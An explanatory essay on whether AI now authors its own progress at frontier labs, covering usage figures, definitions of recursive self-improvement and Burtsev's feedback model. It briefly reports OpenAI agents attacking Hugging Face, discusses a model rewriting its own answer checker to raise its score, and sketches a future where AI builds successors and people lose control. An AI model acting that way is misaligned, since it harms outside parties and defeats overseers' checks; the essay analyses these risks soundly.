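# Is AI the author of its own progress, or does it speed up work that people direct?

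## How a frontier model is built and what AI now does in the process

Frontier labs, such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, develop the most capable AI models. For most of AI's history, people drove every step of building a model. The labs now use their existing models to write code, run experiments, suggest hypotheses and help design the next model. Some observers conclude that AI has begun to author its own progress, while others think it speeds up the work but people still make the decisions. A system that designed and trained its successor with no human help would be the clearest case of recursive self-improvement, though researchers disagree about how much less than that also counts.

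A frontier model is a very large collection of numbers, called parameters, and a training run is the computation that adjusts them. In pretraining, the model learns to predict text by training on an enormous amount of it. Reinforcement learning usually comes later. The model attempts tasks, a grading signal (a test, a score or another model's judgement) rates each attempt, and the training run adjusts the parameters to make high-scoring attempts more likely. All of this uses compute, the computing power that labs need to train, test and run models.

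Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, by Marina Favaro and Jack Clark, describes how the company's staff came to hand work over to AI. Until 2023 they wrote code and documents themselves. Then they began asking chatbots for short snippets and pasting the answers into a text editor. In 2025 they started using coding agents, which could write and edit whole files. An agent is a model that is given tools and a task and acts over many steps without a person directing each one. By 2026 agents also ran the code and delegated hours of work to other agents. In March 2024 Anthropic's Claude Opus 3 had a 50% success rate on software tasks that take a person about four minutes. Two years later Claude Opus 4.6 had the same success rate on tasks that take a person twelve hours.

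### From the first goal to the release

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, breaks AI R&D into more than sixty tasks in *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026). The paper follows the model of O*NET, a database that breaks about 1,000 American occupations into tasks. It groups the AI R&D tasks into six categories (decide, design, build, run, analyse, communicate). Epoch AI considered sorting them by training phase but decided against it, partly because writing experiment code is part of every phase.

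The map includes a scale from 0 to 5 for how far AI has taken over a task. At 2, AI assists while a person leads the work and reviews everything. At 3, it collaborates, doing large parts of the task under close direction. At 4, it leads, completing most of the task from a broad request while a person supervises, corrects and approves. AI works with little or no human involvement only at 5.

The process starts with **goals**, which people still choose. They decide what the next model should do better and which lines of research deserve staff and machines. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) sorted the output of the company's coding agents by Epoch AI's categories and found that high-level planning made up a minimal fraction of it. Anthropic makes the same point by comparing the work of employees with different levels of experience. A new employee fixes a broken export button,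 a more experienced one investigates why the network slows down under load, and a senior one decides what the team should build next quarter. Claude, Anthropic's model, can now take on the first two kinds of assignment but remains much weaker at the third.

The lab also has to obtain **compute**. Executives sign contracts for chips, data centres and electricity, and managers divide the capacity among projects. AI helps keep the machines working. Anthropic describes a routine upgrade that began crashing tens of thousands of training jobs. An engineer gave Claude access to the cluster and little more than some text about the incident. Claude tested one setting at a time, isolated an obscure debugging flag as the cause, reproduced the crash and confirmed a fix in about two hours. Anthropic says such work normally takes two to three days.

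OpenAI's researchers have begun to credit AI with helping to produce **ideas**. OpenAI interviewed them for a follow-up report in November. According to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026), they credited people with the sampled ideas behind GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI began to release around the start of September. For GPT-6.2 Astra, a model only a few months newer, they said Codex, the company's coding agent, had helped generate key insights about pretraining. That wording does not show how much Codex helped, and the same researchers complained about the agents' research judgement and about "AI slop".

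Testing an idea requires **code**, and agents now write most of the code at Anthropic. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports OpenAI's estimates that agents succeeded without human help on 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but on 25% of those that involved writing the code that serves a finished model to users. At Anthropic, an automated Claude reviewer also reads proposed changes before they enter the codebase. In a retrospective test, the company found that reviewing every change this way would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on its chatbot site. People also review code, but they can no longer keep up with the volume, so human review has become a bottleneck.

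**Experiments** typically test a change on a small scale before the lab commits to a large training run. AI is strongest at this work when someone has set the goal and the measure in advance. Anthropic asks each new model to make the training code for a small AI model run as fast as possible while still passing the same correctness checks. Claude Opus 4 averaged about a threefold speedup in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview about 52-fold in April 2026. A skilled researcher needs four to eight hours to reach fourfold. Anthropic warns that these figures depend on how much room for improvement the starting code leaves, and that they should not be read as speedups of real training. At OpenAI, the number of experiments per active experimenter reached a record in August 2026, but the company's compute had also grown, so agents cannot account for the whole increase. It may be more telling that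 OpenAI's researchers now post fewer requests for technical help in one of their main support channels, and that one team has stopped holding office hours for stuck colleagues.

The lab then designs **the successor's training run**. Staff choose the training data, the rewards that define success in reinforcement learning, and the architecture (the arrangement of computations inside the model). They include the ideas that worked in the smaller experiments. Mistakes do the most harm at this stage, and AI seems to contribute least on its own. METR, an independent evaluator, examined Anthropic from the inside between August and October 2026. According to Globaia's summary of the findings, AI was helping researchers there but could not yet produce a major advance in the core of model training on its own. Researchers did speak of "signs of life". METR disclosed in *Independent Assessment of AI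 R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders cannot check much of the basis for these findings.

**Evaluation** tests what the new model can do and how it misbehaves. Models now do much of the grading. For example, Anthropic uses one Claude to judge whether another Claude's coding session succeeded. Automated systems also monitor the agents that do the research. The Chinese technology site IT之家 reports in *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026) that Anthropic's monitors flag about 100,000 transcripts a week for further checks and pass the 50 or so most urgent to human reviewers.

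The last decision is whether to **scale, pause or release**. OpenAI says that people make it. For example, after its agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in the summer of 2026, the company paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Other research continued, some of it under tighter controls.

### What the usage figures measure

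Before Anthropic released a preview of its agent Claude Code in February 2025, Claude wrote a low single-digit percentage of the code that the company merged into its shared codebase. By May 2026, the share was above 80%. In a securities filing that Infobae covered in October 2026, Anthropic put Claude's share of code contributions in September at over 90%. This figure may not be comparable with the 80%, which covered only merged lines that the company could trace to Claude. Anthropic's leaders had cited 90% or more before the filing, but they included scripts and experimental code.

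The volume of code has risen even faster. Lines merged per engineer per day stayed flat from 2021 to 2024. In the second quarter of 2026 they were eight times the 2024 level, and the figure in the filing for the third quarter was more than 45 times. If both figures use the same measure, code per engineer rose more than fivefold in one quarter, and it is hard to believe that research sped up as much.

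OpenAI reports that in mid-August 2026 its research organisation used 3.1 agent-workdays for every workday of human labour. Before June, agents' total running time was still less than the total time people worked. The median researcher used more than $600 of AI a day at the prices OpenAI charges customers, and the researcher at the 90th percentile used more than $7,000. The Rundown AI reports that by October the median had reached $2,400 a day and agents ran for an average of 5.7 agent-workdays per researcher per day.

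The figure of 3.1 agent-workdays means 24.8 hours of running time for every eight-hour human day, added up over agents that work in parallel, as Jungco (2026) explains in *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here*. An agent that spends six hours on a dead end adds six hours to the total. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*, misread the figure as more than three days of research output for each human day. Success rates come closer to measuring useful work. In October, OpenAI's agents completed without help an estimated 46% of delegated tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March, and 35% of four-to-eight-hour tasks, up from 13%. These rates may have risen simply because researchers became better at picking tasks that agents can do.

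Lines of code have a similar weakness, and Anthropic concedes that the eightfold rise "is almost certainly an overstatement" of the gain in productivity. One reason is that when code is easier to produce, people write code they would once have skipped. In an earlier staff survey, Anthropic found that 27% of the work Claude assisted with would not otherwise have happened. Some of that work is valuable. In April 2026 Claude shipped more than 800 fixes for one class of errors, which the supervising engineer thought would have taken a person four years. But nobody would have spent those four years, so it makes little sense to count them as time saved. In October 2025 Redwood Research, an AI safety group, published a guess that engineers would become less than twice as productive even with AI writing 90% of the code, because so much of the extra code has very low value. Agents have improved a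 lot since then, but the reasoning doesn't depend on how good they are.

The other reason is that coding is only part of a researcher's job, as Thomas Kwa points out. Kwa works at METR but was giving a personal view that some colleagues reject. Suppose coding used to fill half the week, and every useful result still needs the same mix of coding and other work. If AI makes the coding *s* times faster, output rises by a factor of 1/(0.5 + 0.5/*s*). An eightfold speedup then yields about 1.8 times the results, and no speedup can more than double the results or the amount of useful code. So where engineers merge eight times as much code, either the mix has changed or a lot of the new code is worth less per line. Epoch AI has tried a better measure on the public code of OpenAI's Codex. It has three AI models estimate how long an experienced engineer without AI would need to reproduce each merged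 change. That corrects for padding, but not for changes that nobody needed.

None of these measures shows who chose the work. Claude could write 90% of the code in a lab where people specify every function, or in one where they give it a single sentence of instruction. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* addresses the question more directly by rating the company's research and development tasks on Epoch AI's scale. IT之家 reports that in August 2026 Claude led about 26% of the work, up from under 1% in February, that more than 90% was rated "collaborates" or higher, and that none was fully autonomous. Anthropic drew up the list from about 15,000 sampled tasks and Claude did the rating, so the results warrant some caution. Even if the ratings are accurate, "leads" describes a task that a person requested and will approve.

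### Three senses of authorship

Suppose a family commissions a house with three bedrooms and a workshop. An architect draws the plans, and a builder's crew builds it. Who made the house depends on what "made" means. The crew has a strong claim because they handled nearly every brick, but the family and the architect decided what sort of house it would be. If a wall cracks a year later, the building firm may be responsible, even though a subcontractor's apprentice laid the bricks and the firm's owner never visited the site.

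"Made" can refer to causal contribution (what made the thing happen), direction (who chose its aims) or accountability (who must answer for it). The share of code that AI writes is only rough evidence of causal contribution, because AI could write all of the code and still be easy to replace. AI's causal contribution depends on how much slower progress would be without it.

Direction is a matter of degree because an aim contains smaller aims. A family may decide to build a workshop, while the architect chooses where the window goes and the bricklayer chooses which brick to pick up. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), an analysis of about 400,000 Claude Code sessions, found that in a typical session people make most of the decisions about what to do and Claude makes most of those about how to do it. The Rundown AI relays a case from inside Anthropic in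 which Claude diagnosed a broken pipeline, repaired it, tested the repair, and asked an engineer whether to deploy it. Claude chose the method and did nearly all the work, but the engineer had the final say. If the fix had brought down a service, customers would have held Anthropic responsible.

Much of the dispute over AI's role in its own progress comes from mixing these senses. One person cites the 90% code share as proof that AI is building itself, and another replies that people at OpenAI still set the research priorities. Both have their facts right, but they have not yet contradicted each other, because the first is talking about contribution and the second about direction. They would disagree over whether an engineer who approves an agent's plan after reading it for a minute has directed anything.

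## What counts as recursive self-improvement

Some definitions of recursive self-improvement exclude work whose aims a person still sets, so whether a one-minute approval counts as direction affects whether a lab's work qualifies. Others allow people to stay in charge, provided that each improvement in AI makes the next one easier. The older definitions date from before AI could do useful work on AI, so they fit today's labs rather awkwardly.

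### From the ultraintelligent machine to the Gödel machine

In 1965 the British statistician I. J. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses every human at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is an intellectual activity, such a machine could design better machines than people can, and Good thought an "intelligence explosion" would follow. Yampolskiy (2015), in *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software*, quotes the passage next to similar ones that Marvin Minsky and John von Neumann published in 1966. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) point out in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* that Good's argument describes feedback in the development of a technology. The argument doesn't require a program that edits its own code.

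Even if each generation of AI improves on the last, it's doubtful that an intelligence explosion follows. If the first gain is 10 points and each later gain is half the one before, improvement never stops, but the total gain never exceeds 20 points. The philosopher David Chalmers, whose version of the argument for an explosion Yampolskiy summarises, rules this out with his proportionality thesis, which assumes that an increase in intelligence brings a proportionate increase in the capacity to design the next generation. J. S. Hall makes a related point. If people can eventually build an AI that equals a human, that AI could also build its own equal, but it doesn't follow that either could keep improving without limit.

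Yudkowsky (2002), in *Levels of Organization in General Intelligence*, described a "seed AI", a system that starts with modest intelligence and takes part in its own improvement. In what he called a weakly self-improving process, an improver that stays the same works on a growing body of material. His example is human culture, in which knowledge has grown exponentially because it makes more knowledge easier to acquire, but the brains doing the learning have hardly changed. In a strongly self-improving process, the gains also make the improver more intelligent. Yudkowsky thought that at first, while the AI was weak and its programmers were good, the programmers would account for nearly all the progress.

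He later put the idea mathematically, in an exchange with the economist Robin Hanson in the comments on *sustained strong recursion*. Without recursion, capability *y* is some function of time, *y* = F(*t*). With recursion, the rate of improvement depends on the level already reached, d*y*/d*t* = F(*y*). Everything then turns on F:

- If F(*y*) = 1/*y*, each gain slows the next, and capability grows only like the square root of time.
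- If F(*y*) = *y*, growth is exponential.
- If F(*y*) = *y*² and *y* starts at 1, then *y* = 1/(1 − *t*), which becomes infinite at *t* = 1. Mathematicians call this hyperbolic growth, and a real system would hit some limit first.

So recursion can speed progress up or slow it down. Yudkowsky agreed that many such loops stall, and his example was the self-optimising compiler, a program that translates code into machine instructions and can also process its own code. In Yampolskiy's illustration of a similar case, an optimiser applied to itself might gain 20% the first time, 3% the second, and nothing after a few more rounds. Hanson objected instead that Yudkowsky had called an earlier effort "not recursive enough", even though Yudkowsky's definition didn't allow for degrees.

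*Gödel Machines* (Schmidhuber, 2003) describes a theoretical machine that must meet the strictest standard for changing its own code. Its program starts with one part that acts in the world and another that searches for proofs. It also contains axioms about its hardware, environment, initial code and utility function, which is typically the expected sum of future rewards. The proof searcher looks for a rewrite and a proof that making it now yields more utility than leaving the code alone. Once it finds such a proof, the machine makes the change, which may replace any part of the program, including the proof searcher. Because leaving the code alone means continuing to search, the proof must also account for the chance of finding a better rewrite later.

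The machine has to ignore any helpful change that it cannot prove helpful. Gödel showed that any consistent formal system that includes arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable, and the machine's limited time and memory leave it unable to prove many more. It is hard to imagine axioms from which anyone could prove that a new mixture of training data will make a language model a better programmer. Labs instead try the mixture and measure the result. Yampolskiy also considered this experimental route, in which a system has enough scientific skill to engineer and test its own replacement. In 2015 he wrote that the field's fundamental open problem was whether any system could deliberately invent a more capable one.

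Yampolskiy also distinguished three things that people often confuse. **Self-modification** changes a program's code without improving it, as when a computer virus rewrites itself to escape detection. **Self-improvement** makes a program better at its task, usually by tuning it against a fixed measure, and the returns soon diminish. **Recursive self-improvement** requires that the system "gets better at getting better", enough that it could replace its whole approach several times. Inventing a faster kind of memory would count, but buying more memory does not.

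After a few such replacements, little of the original code would be left, and Yampolskiy wondered what the "self" could then be. He suggested reading RSI as "recursive source-code improvement", in which a system builds a different system that is better at achieving the same goals. He put teams of people and AI in a separate category, indirect recursive improvement. He was reluctant to call their work self-improvement because the scientists do not get any smarter.

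### How labs and researchers use the term in 2026

Anthropic defines recursive self-improvement as an AI system "fully autonomously designing and developing its own successor", and says nobody has reached this point. The definition requires full autonomy but sets no minimum speed, so a system that took ten years to build a slightly better successor by itself would meet it.

Anthropic's forecasts distinguish AI that does most of the development work from AI that builds its successor "fully autonomously". In the first scenario, the gains compound while people continue to set research directions and judge results. Anthropic thinks the evidence points towards this future, but does not call it recursive self-improvement. It keeps that term for the scenario in which AI systems build their successors and compute largely determines the pace. Even there, it expects people to work on oversight and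 verification, so "fully autonomously" refers only to building the successor.

OpenAI has spoken more loosely of early signs of recursive self-improvement. This wording suits a gradual process better than a strict threshold does, but the claim is hard to refute, since almost any useful contribution by AI to AI research could count as an early sign.

In *From AGI to ASI*, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026) define recursive self-improvement much more broadly, as a process in which AI helps with its own research and development, this leads to better AI, and the better AI helps more. They use "self" only to mean that the process feeds back into itself, and they would accept "recursive auto-improvement" as a name. This avoids the objection that there is no "self" to improve.

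Genewein and colleagues describe three ways the feedback can work, each with a parallel in human evolution. AI can improve the code and designs of later systems, much as genes carry the plan of a body. It can leave behind data, tools and proofs that save later systems effort, as culture does for people. Groups of agents can also divide work, specialise, and spend the resources they save on further growth. AlphaZero, the DeepMind program that taught itself chess and Go, is an example of the second. Its design stayed fixed while each version learned from games that earlier versions had played.

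Genewein and colleagues say that weak loops of this kind, with people still involved, are "arguably already at play". Their examples include software that searches for better network architectures and AI that helps design chips. Engineers were using such tools years before any AI could write a research codebase. If these tools count, recursive self-improvement has been happening for years, and the term no longer refers specifically to what worries people about it.

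Sienicki and Sienicki separate three claims: AI can assist AI research, better AI can strengthen that assistance, and AI systems can do much of the work of generating, testing and implementing successive improvements with limited human direction. They call the third autonomous recursive self-improvement. Evidence for the first claim, such as the share of code that AI writes, does not establish the other two.

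Some researchers use "recursive" for weaker kinds of improvement than any of these. In *ReSI*, Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built an automated loop that makes models safer. In each round, the system attacks a model, tries training methods on the attacks that worked, and passes the best version to the next round if it has kept its other abilities. The researchers acknowledge that only the model changes, and that the search procedure and tests stay fixed. In Yampolskiy's terms, this is self-improvement but not recursive self-improvement, because the process never gets better at improving the model.

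### What the system improves, and who checks it

*Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, July 2026), a survey of 1,250 papers from 2024 to 2026, aims to organize this vocabulary. It sorts the papers' methods along two axes. The first is what the system improves.

| Category | What changes | Example | Papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deployment-time | Outputs, or the tools and memory around a model in use | A model criticises its draft and revises it | 393 |
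| Training-time | The model's parameters | A model trains on solutions that it wrote itself | 340 |
| Self-evaluation | The tests and judges that define "better" | A model learns to grade each step of an argument | 318 |
| Automated research | The research process | Agents propose and run experiments | 139 |

The remaining 60 papers deal with theory, limits and safety.

The second axis is loop closure, the degree to which an improvement cycle runs without a human step. At the lowest level, a person reviews every change. At the middle level, an automatic check such as a test suite validates changes, while people audit the outcomes and decide what to deploy. At the highest level, a closed loop, the system generates, validates and applies its own changes with no human review. Nearly all the papers belong at the middle level.

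Chen and colleagues' main distinction is between bounded self-refinement and open-ended recursive self-improvement, which they define as changing both the system and the criteria or machinery of improvement. A model that practises mathematics against a fixed answer checker is an example of the bounded kind, because "better" always means more correct answers and anyone can measure its progress. If the model could also rewrite the checker, it might raise its score by making the checker more lenient, and there would be no outside standard left by which to detect this.

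Closing the loop further does not always bring more improvement. The survey describes an influential finding that language models largely fail to correct their own reasoning without outside feedback, and sometimes make their answers worse. Researchers have since tied most new systems to an external check, such as running the code. According to Chen and colleagues, this made the systems less autonomous but more reliable.

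The sorting is rough. The team sorted the papers mostly by keyword rules, a single annotator made the corrections, and about 54 of the 379 papers that the team added in a second search are only loosely relevant. A more serious problem is that the survey can include only what labs publish, so the fact that it found few closed loops is weak evidence about what happens inside a frontier lab. The two axes also record who checks an improvement against a standard but not who chose the standard, which is a large part of what direction means.

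### When a loop sustains itself

None of these categories shows whether gains build on one another. Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, offers a mathematical test for this. His "system" is the whole research operation, including its models, people, computers and evaluation procedures. The test uses three quantities:

- The gain, *a*, is how strongly an increase in AI's research capability would raise research productivity if nothing got lost on the way.
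- Operational closure, χ, is the fraction of that gain that survives review, testing and training and reaches the next system.
- Hardening, σ, is how quickly further progress becomes more difficult as researchers use up the easier ideas.

The loop amplifies itself when R = χ*a*/σ is greater than 1. R is like an epidemic's reproduction number, which is above 1 when each case causes more than one new case. It is also the kind of quantity that Hanson found missing, since a loop with an R of 0.9 is not recursive enough to amplify itself.

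One of Burtsev's scenarios shows how the test works. He measures capability on a scale where the present is 0 and the limit of the current research paradigm is 1. He sets the gain at 3, initial closure at 0.5 and initial hardening at 2. If capability rises by 0.01, the feedback raises research productivity by 3 × 0.5 × 1%, or 1.5%, while hardening lowers it by 2 × 1%, or 2%. The improvement therefore makes the next one slightly slower, and R is 1.5/2 = 0.75.

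Burtsev assumes that closure increases as AI becomes more capable. At a capability of 0.2, closure is about 0.88 and hardening is 2.5. The same small step now adds about 2.6% and removes 2.5%, so R is about 1.06 and gains have begun to build on one another. R falls below 1 again at a capability of about 0.3, because hardening keeps increasing while closure can never exceed 1. A new research paradigm could move the limit further away and restart the loop.

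This brief period makes a large difference in the model. Burtsev marks 0.5 on his scale as artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning broad human-level competence, and 0.8 as superintelligence. Without feedback, the system reaches AGI after 24 years and superintelligence after 96. With a gain of 3, it reaches them after 12.9 and 24.7 years. With a gain of 0.5, R stays well below 1, but the times still fall to 21.4 and 74.1 years. AI can therefore speed up its own development considerably without a self-sustaining loop.

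Fast progress can also be mistaken for a self-amplifying loop. A lab that doubles its baseline research effort, for instance by buying more compute, moves twice as fast at every level of capability. That need not change the gain, the closure or the hardening, so R can stay the same. Burtsev concludes that rapid progress is neither necessary nor sufficient evidence of a self-amplifying loop. Early on, a loop with R just above 1 would look like ordinary progress.

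Delay limits the speed of even a strong loop. An improvement can't help with the next round until it is part of a finished successor, which Burtsev assumes takes half a year. If R is 1.5, the effect of an extra improvement can grow at most 1.5-fold per cycle, or 2.25-fold per year. More research effort brings the system closer to that limit, but only a shorter cycle raises it.

Operational closure is different from the survey's loop closure. A lab where people review everything quickly and well can have high operational closure, because most of AI's useful contributions reach the next model. Operational closure can be low even in a fully automated lab if most of its output fails testing. Removing people increases loop closure by definition, but it increases R only if they were losing more of the gain than they were preserving.

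The loop can also extend beyond one lab. Suppose two labs each have an R of 0.7 alone, and each benefits from the other's published work and shared tools with a strength of 0.4. For two identical labs these numbers add up, so the pair has an R of 1.1 and the loop sustains itself, though neither lab would find this if it examined only itself.

All the numbers in these scenarios are assumptions. Burtsev took the 24-year baseline from surveys of experts, and he says no direct estimates exist for the gain, for how closure rises, or for how progress gets harder. According to his model, measuring these would settle the matter.

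### One laboratory under seven definitions

The definitions differ on what improves, how autonomous the process is, whether gains have to compound, and what the "self" is. The last column of the table shows whether each definition would include a hypothetical lab where AI writes most of the code, people choose the projects, and progress is twice as fast as it was two years ago.

| Definition | What improves | Autonomy | Must gains compound? | The "self" | This lab? |
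|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yudkowsky, strong self-improvement | The improver's intelligence | Can start low | They must feed back | One AI | In part |
| Schmidhuber | Any part of the code | Complete | No, each change needs a proof | One program | No |
| Yampolskiy | The ability to improve | Complete, or shared in the indirect form | Yes | A system and its replacements | Indirect at most |
| Anthropic | The successor | Full | No | An AI and its successor | No |
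| Genewein and colleagues | AI, through its help with research | Any degree | Better AI must help more | Any process that feeds back | Yes, weakly |
| Chen and colleagues, open-ended | The system and its criteria | Closed loop | No | Not fixed | No |
| Burtsev, R above 1 | Research capability | Any degree | Yes | The whole research operation | Unknown |

The lab fails Anthropic's test because people choose the projects, and it would still fail if progress were a hundred times faster. It passes Genewein and colleagues' test as long as its newer models help with research more than the older ones did, and it probably passed before progress doubled too.

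Yudkowsky's 2002 paper includes a four-stage scale that fits this lab well. At the third stage, AI has taken over a significant part of the work, but progress still depends almost entirely on the programmers' creativity. At the fourth, AI and programmers make roughly the same kinds of improvement, but the programmers are better at it. The lab is at the third stage if its people supply ideas that AI could not, and at the fourth if their ideas are just better than AI's.

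How closed the loop is depends on what engineers do with the code AI writes. If they read every change, a person is in the loop, but if they rely on automatic tests and audit the results, the lab has moved to the middle level of closure. A lab can make this shift without anyone deciding to, because AI writes more code than the staff can read.

Under Burtsev's test, we can conclude very little from the doubling alone. If staff and compute stayed constant, and a gain in capability that used to take the lab twelve months now takes six, then R must have been above 1 for at least part of that time, because something had to outweigh the growing difficulty. The loop is still amplifying if the next gains of the same size take four months and then three, but it has stopped amplifying if they take six months each. But frontier labs keep adding compute, and a lab that has bought many new chips could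 double its pace with R well below 1.

Anthropic's definition and Burtsev's can also lead to opposite answers. An AI that runs a lab entirely by itself and builds a series of successors, each a smaller advance than the last and slower to arrive, meets Anthropic's definition but has an R below 1. If people instead choose every project at a lab with constant staff and compute, and equal gains take twelve months, then six, then four, then three, the lab's R is above 1 but it does not meet Anthropic's definition. A company safety threshold would have to cover both autonomy and acceleration to catch both labs.

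## The case that AI is becoming the author of its own progress

The argument for AI authorship comes in pieces, from several people who do not all draw the same conclusion. Put together, it runs like this:

1. People supply the goal but no longer the method. This is how Favaro and Clark describe engineering at Anthropic.
2. Most progress is incremental work of the kind that AI now does. Favaro and Clark think so, and so do the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (2026), and the policy writer Dean Ball, in *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)* (2026).
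3. The human share of the work keeps shrinking. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, follows the trend towards full automation in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026).
4. Each gain makes the next one easier. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but was giving her own opinion, treats something close to this as the default expectation in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026).
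5. So the explanation of AI progress runs more and more through AI systems, and less through people.

### Goals without methods

By May 2026, Claude succeeded at 76% of the most open-ended coding tasks that Anthropic's staff gave it, up 50 percentage points in six months, though another Claude judged the results. Anthropic defines these as tasks that nobody has fully specified and for which the engineer does not know the solution in advance.

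Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, also wrote a longer argument under his own name, *Automating AI Research* (2026). One test he cites, PostTrainBench, is close to a small-scale version of building a successor. An agent receives a benchmark and a small model that has only been pretrained, and must raise the model's score using any further training method. In April 2026 the best agents reached 25% to 28%, compared with 51% for the versions that the labs' own researchers trained.

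In both cases someone else set the goal. Favaro and Clark also make a weaker claim about Claude's research than about its engineering. They say it can match skilled people at carrying out a well-specified experiment. When Anthropic's agents studied whether a weak model can supervise a stronger one, the agents designed every experiment, but people chose the problem and wrote the scoring rubric.

### How much of the progress is incremental

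Researchers do seem to spend most of their time on small steps. Ball describes them grinding out small gains in architecture, data and infrastructure, and imagines a lab where 800 of 1,000 researchers do this while 200 look for new paradigms. Favaro and Clark say that ideas as important as the transformer, the architecture behind today's language models, arrive years apart. In between, researchers scale something up, see what breaks, fix it and try again. Patel says that labs care whether a training recipe works and hardly at all about theory for its own sake. In mathematics, one good new concept can be worth more than a long list of settled conjectures, but an AI lab would be happy with a long list of solved problems.

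But the number of small steps doesn't show how much progress they add up to. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho et al., 2024) estimated that better algorithms made pretraining more than 10,000 times as efficient in about a decade. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson et al., 2025) looked for the sources of such a gain by removing improvements from a small transformer and measuring how much more compute it then needed to perform as well. Most of the improvements reduced the compute needed by less than a factor of two, and all of them together by less than a factor of ten.

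The transformer's own advantage over the older LSTM architecture grew with the amount of compute. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that at 2023 compute levels, it increased efficiency by a factor of 352. A better balance between model size and training data added a further factor of 3.7, and all the improvements they could account for came to a factor of 3,360. Because these factors multiply, their shares of the gain are compared using logarithms. The two innovations together account for 88% of it, and the transformer alone for about 72%. If this is right, a single idea did more for efficiency than all the smaller improvements combined, even if it took few of the field's working hours.

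The estimate is shaky because it extrapolates from models with at most 29 million parameters, and Ho and colleagues had attributed only about 20% of the gains to the transformer. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, also found more support for the incremental picture. They trained small models on different combinations of each year's public data and model recipes. Between 2019 and 2025, better data made training 12 times as efficient, and better recipes made it 3.7 times as efficient. Patel says the data improved mainly because researchers got better at filtering it and at generating synthetic text, which sounds like work that agents could do. But the transformer dates from 2017, so a comparison that starts in 2019 doesn't capture the gains from its introduction.

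Patel thinks even the transformer was less of a leap than it looks. The AI researcher Sholto Douglas told him that people could have invented it two years earlier, because many researchers already knew about attention, its main ingredient. If so, inventing it meant connecting known ideas, which AI has become very good at in mathematics. Patel may be right, but capable people had the ingredients for two years and didn't combine them, and the combination is much easier to see once you know it works.

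### Shrinking shares and compounding gains

Anthropic's own ratings show the human share of the work shrinking as Claude leads more of it. Mowshowitz cites Benjamin Todd's extrapolation of those ratings, in which Claude leads the company's research by mid-2027 and nearly automates it fully by the end of that year. Clark thinks there is a more than 60% chance that AI research and development with no human involvement will happen by the end of 2028.

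These forecasts assume that the remaining tasks will be about as easy to hand over to AI as the earlier ones, but people may have kept the tasks that are hardest to hand over. John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell, says in ABC News' *Will AI models achieve the ability to improve autonomously?* (2026) that people have for years used one generation of models to write code for the next. He says attempts to have AI improve AI have brought minor gains but no big creative leaps.

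The premise about compounding needs more careful wording, because Cotra thinks that each new improvement to an algorithm is harder to find than the last, and that faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner. A better model can make the search easier by doing more of it. On her account, AI's help has to keep growing just to sustain the new pace, and progress accelerates only if the help grows faster than that. Burtsev uses R to describe the same competition between feedback and the growing difficulty of further progress. Mowshowitz reads METR's report on Anthropic as showing no bottleneck that would stop further acceleration, though Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks.

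Nathan Lambert disagrees in Interconnects' *Lossy self-improvement*, accepting that self-improvement is real but denying that it leads to a fast takeoff. Ball leaves the matter open. He starts with efficiency gains of 400% a year at a lab, a figure he attributes to Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. If gains rose in proportion to the number of researchers, ten times as many researchers, most of them automated, would bring gains of 4,000%. Ball thinks that unlikely because people may already have found most of the worthwhile gains, and he also considers 800% and 480%.

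Gundlach and colleagues' results make compounding a little less likely too. If an algorithm helps only at large scale, some of the progress credited to research came from buying more chips, and automated researchers with a fixed supply of chips could not repeat it. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, agrees but expects the effect to be small. He argues that labs probably measure their algorithms every few months, so growth in compute has little time to inflate the result.

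### Anthropic's three scenarios

Anthropic does not claim that the loop is closed, and it says that full recursive self-improvement is not inevitable. It describes three possible futures.

The trend could stall. Curves that look exponential may turn out S-shaped, perhaps because more data and compute cannot produce the judgement of a great researcher. The field would then have to wait for an idea that replaces the transformer. A shortage of chips or electricity could also slow progress. Anthropic thinks a stall is unlikely, because none of the capabilities it can measure has levelled off.

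More likely, in its view, the gains will compound while people keep setting directions. A company of 100 people might do the work of 10,000 or even 100,000. The parts of the work that AI has not sped up would limit the overall pace, a principle known in computing as Amdahl's law. Anthropic's staff already have far more new ideas, tools and simulations than they can pursue. In one respect this makes human choice more important, because when a lab can run almost any experiment overnight, a lot depends on which ones people pick.

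In the remaining scenario, AI systems build their own successors. This is the only one of the three in which AI would direct the work as well as do it. Anthropic is least certain here about alignment, meaning whether the systems would keep to the aims people intended. The systems might find solutions people have missed, or be wise enough to halt development. Or the rare faults in today's models might become more frequent and harder to understand with each generation, until people lose control.

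### If choosing the problem matters most

Favaro and Clark themselves raise the objection that people still choose which problems to pursue, and that this may be the work that matters most. The researcher Yang makes a similar point in the German magazine Der Spiegel (2026). He says a truly self-learning system would need only the instruction to develop a superintelligence, and would break that goal down by itself. Today people still decide which part of the code AI should improve.

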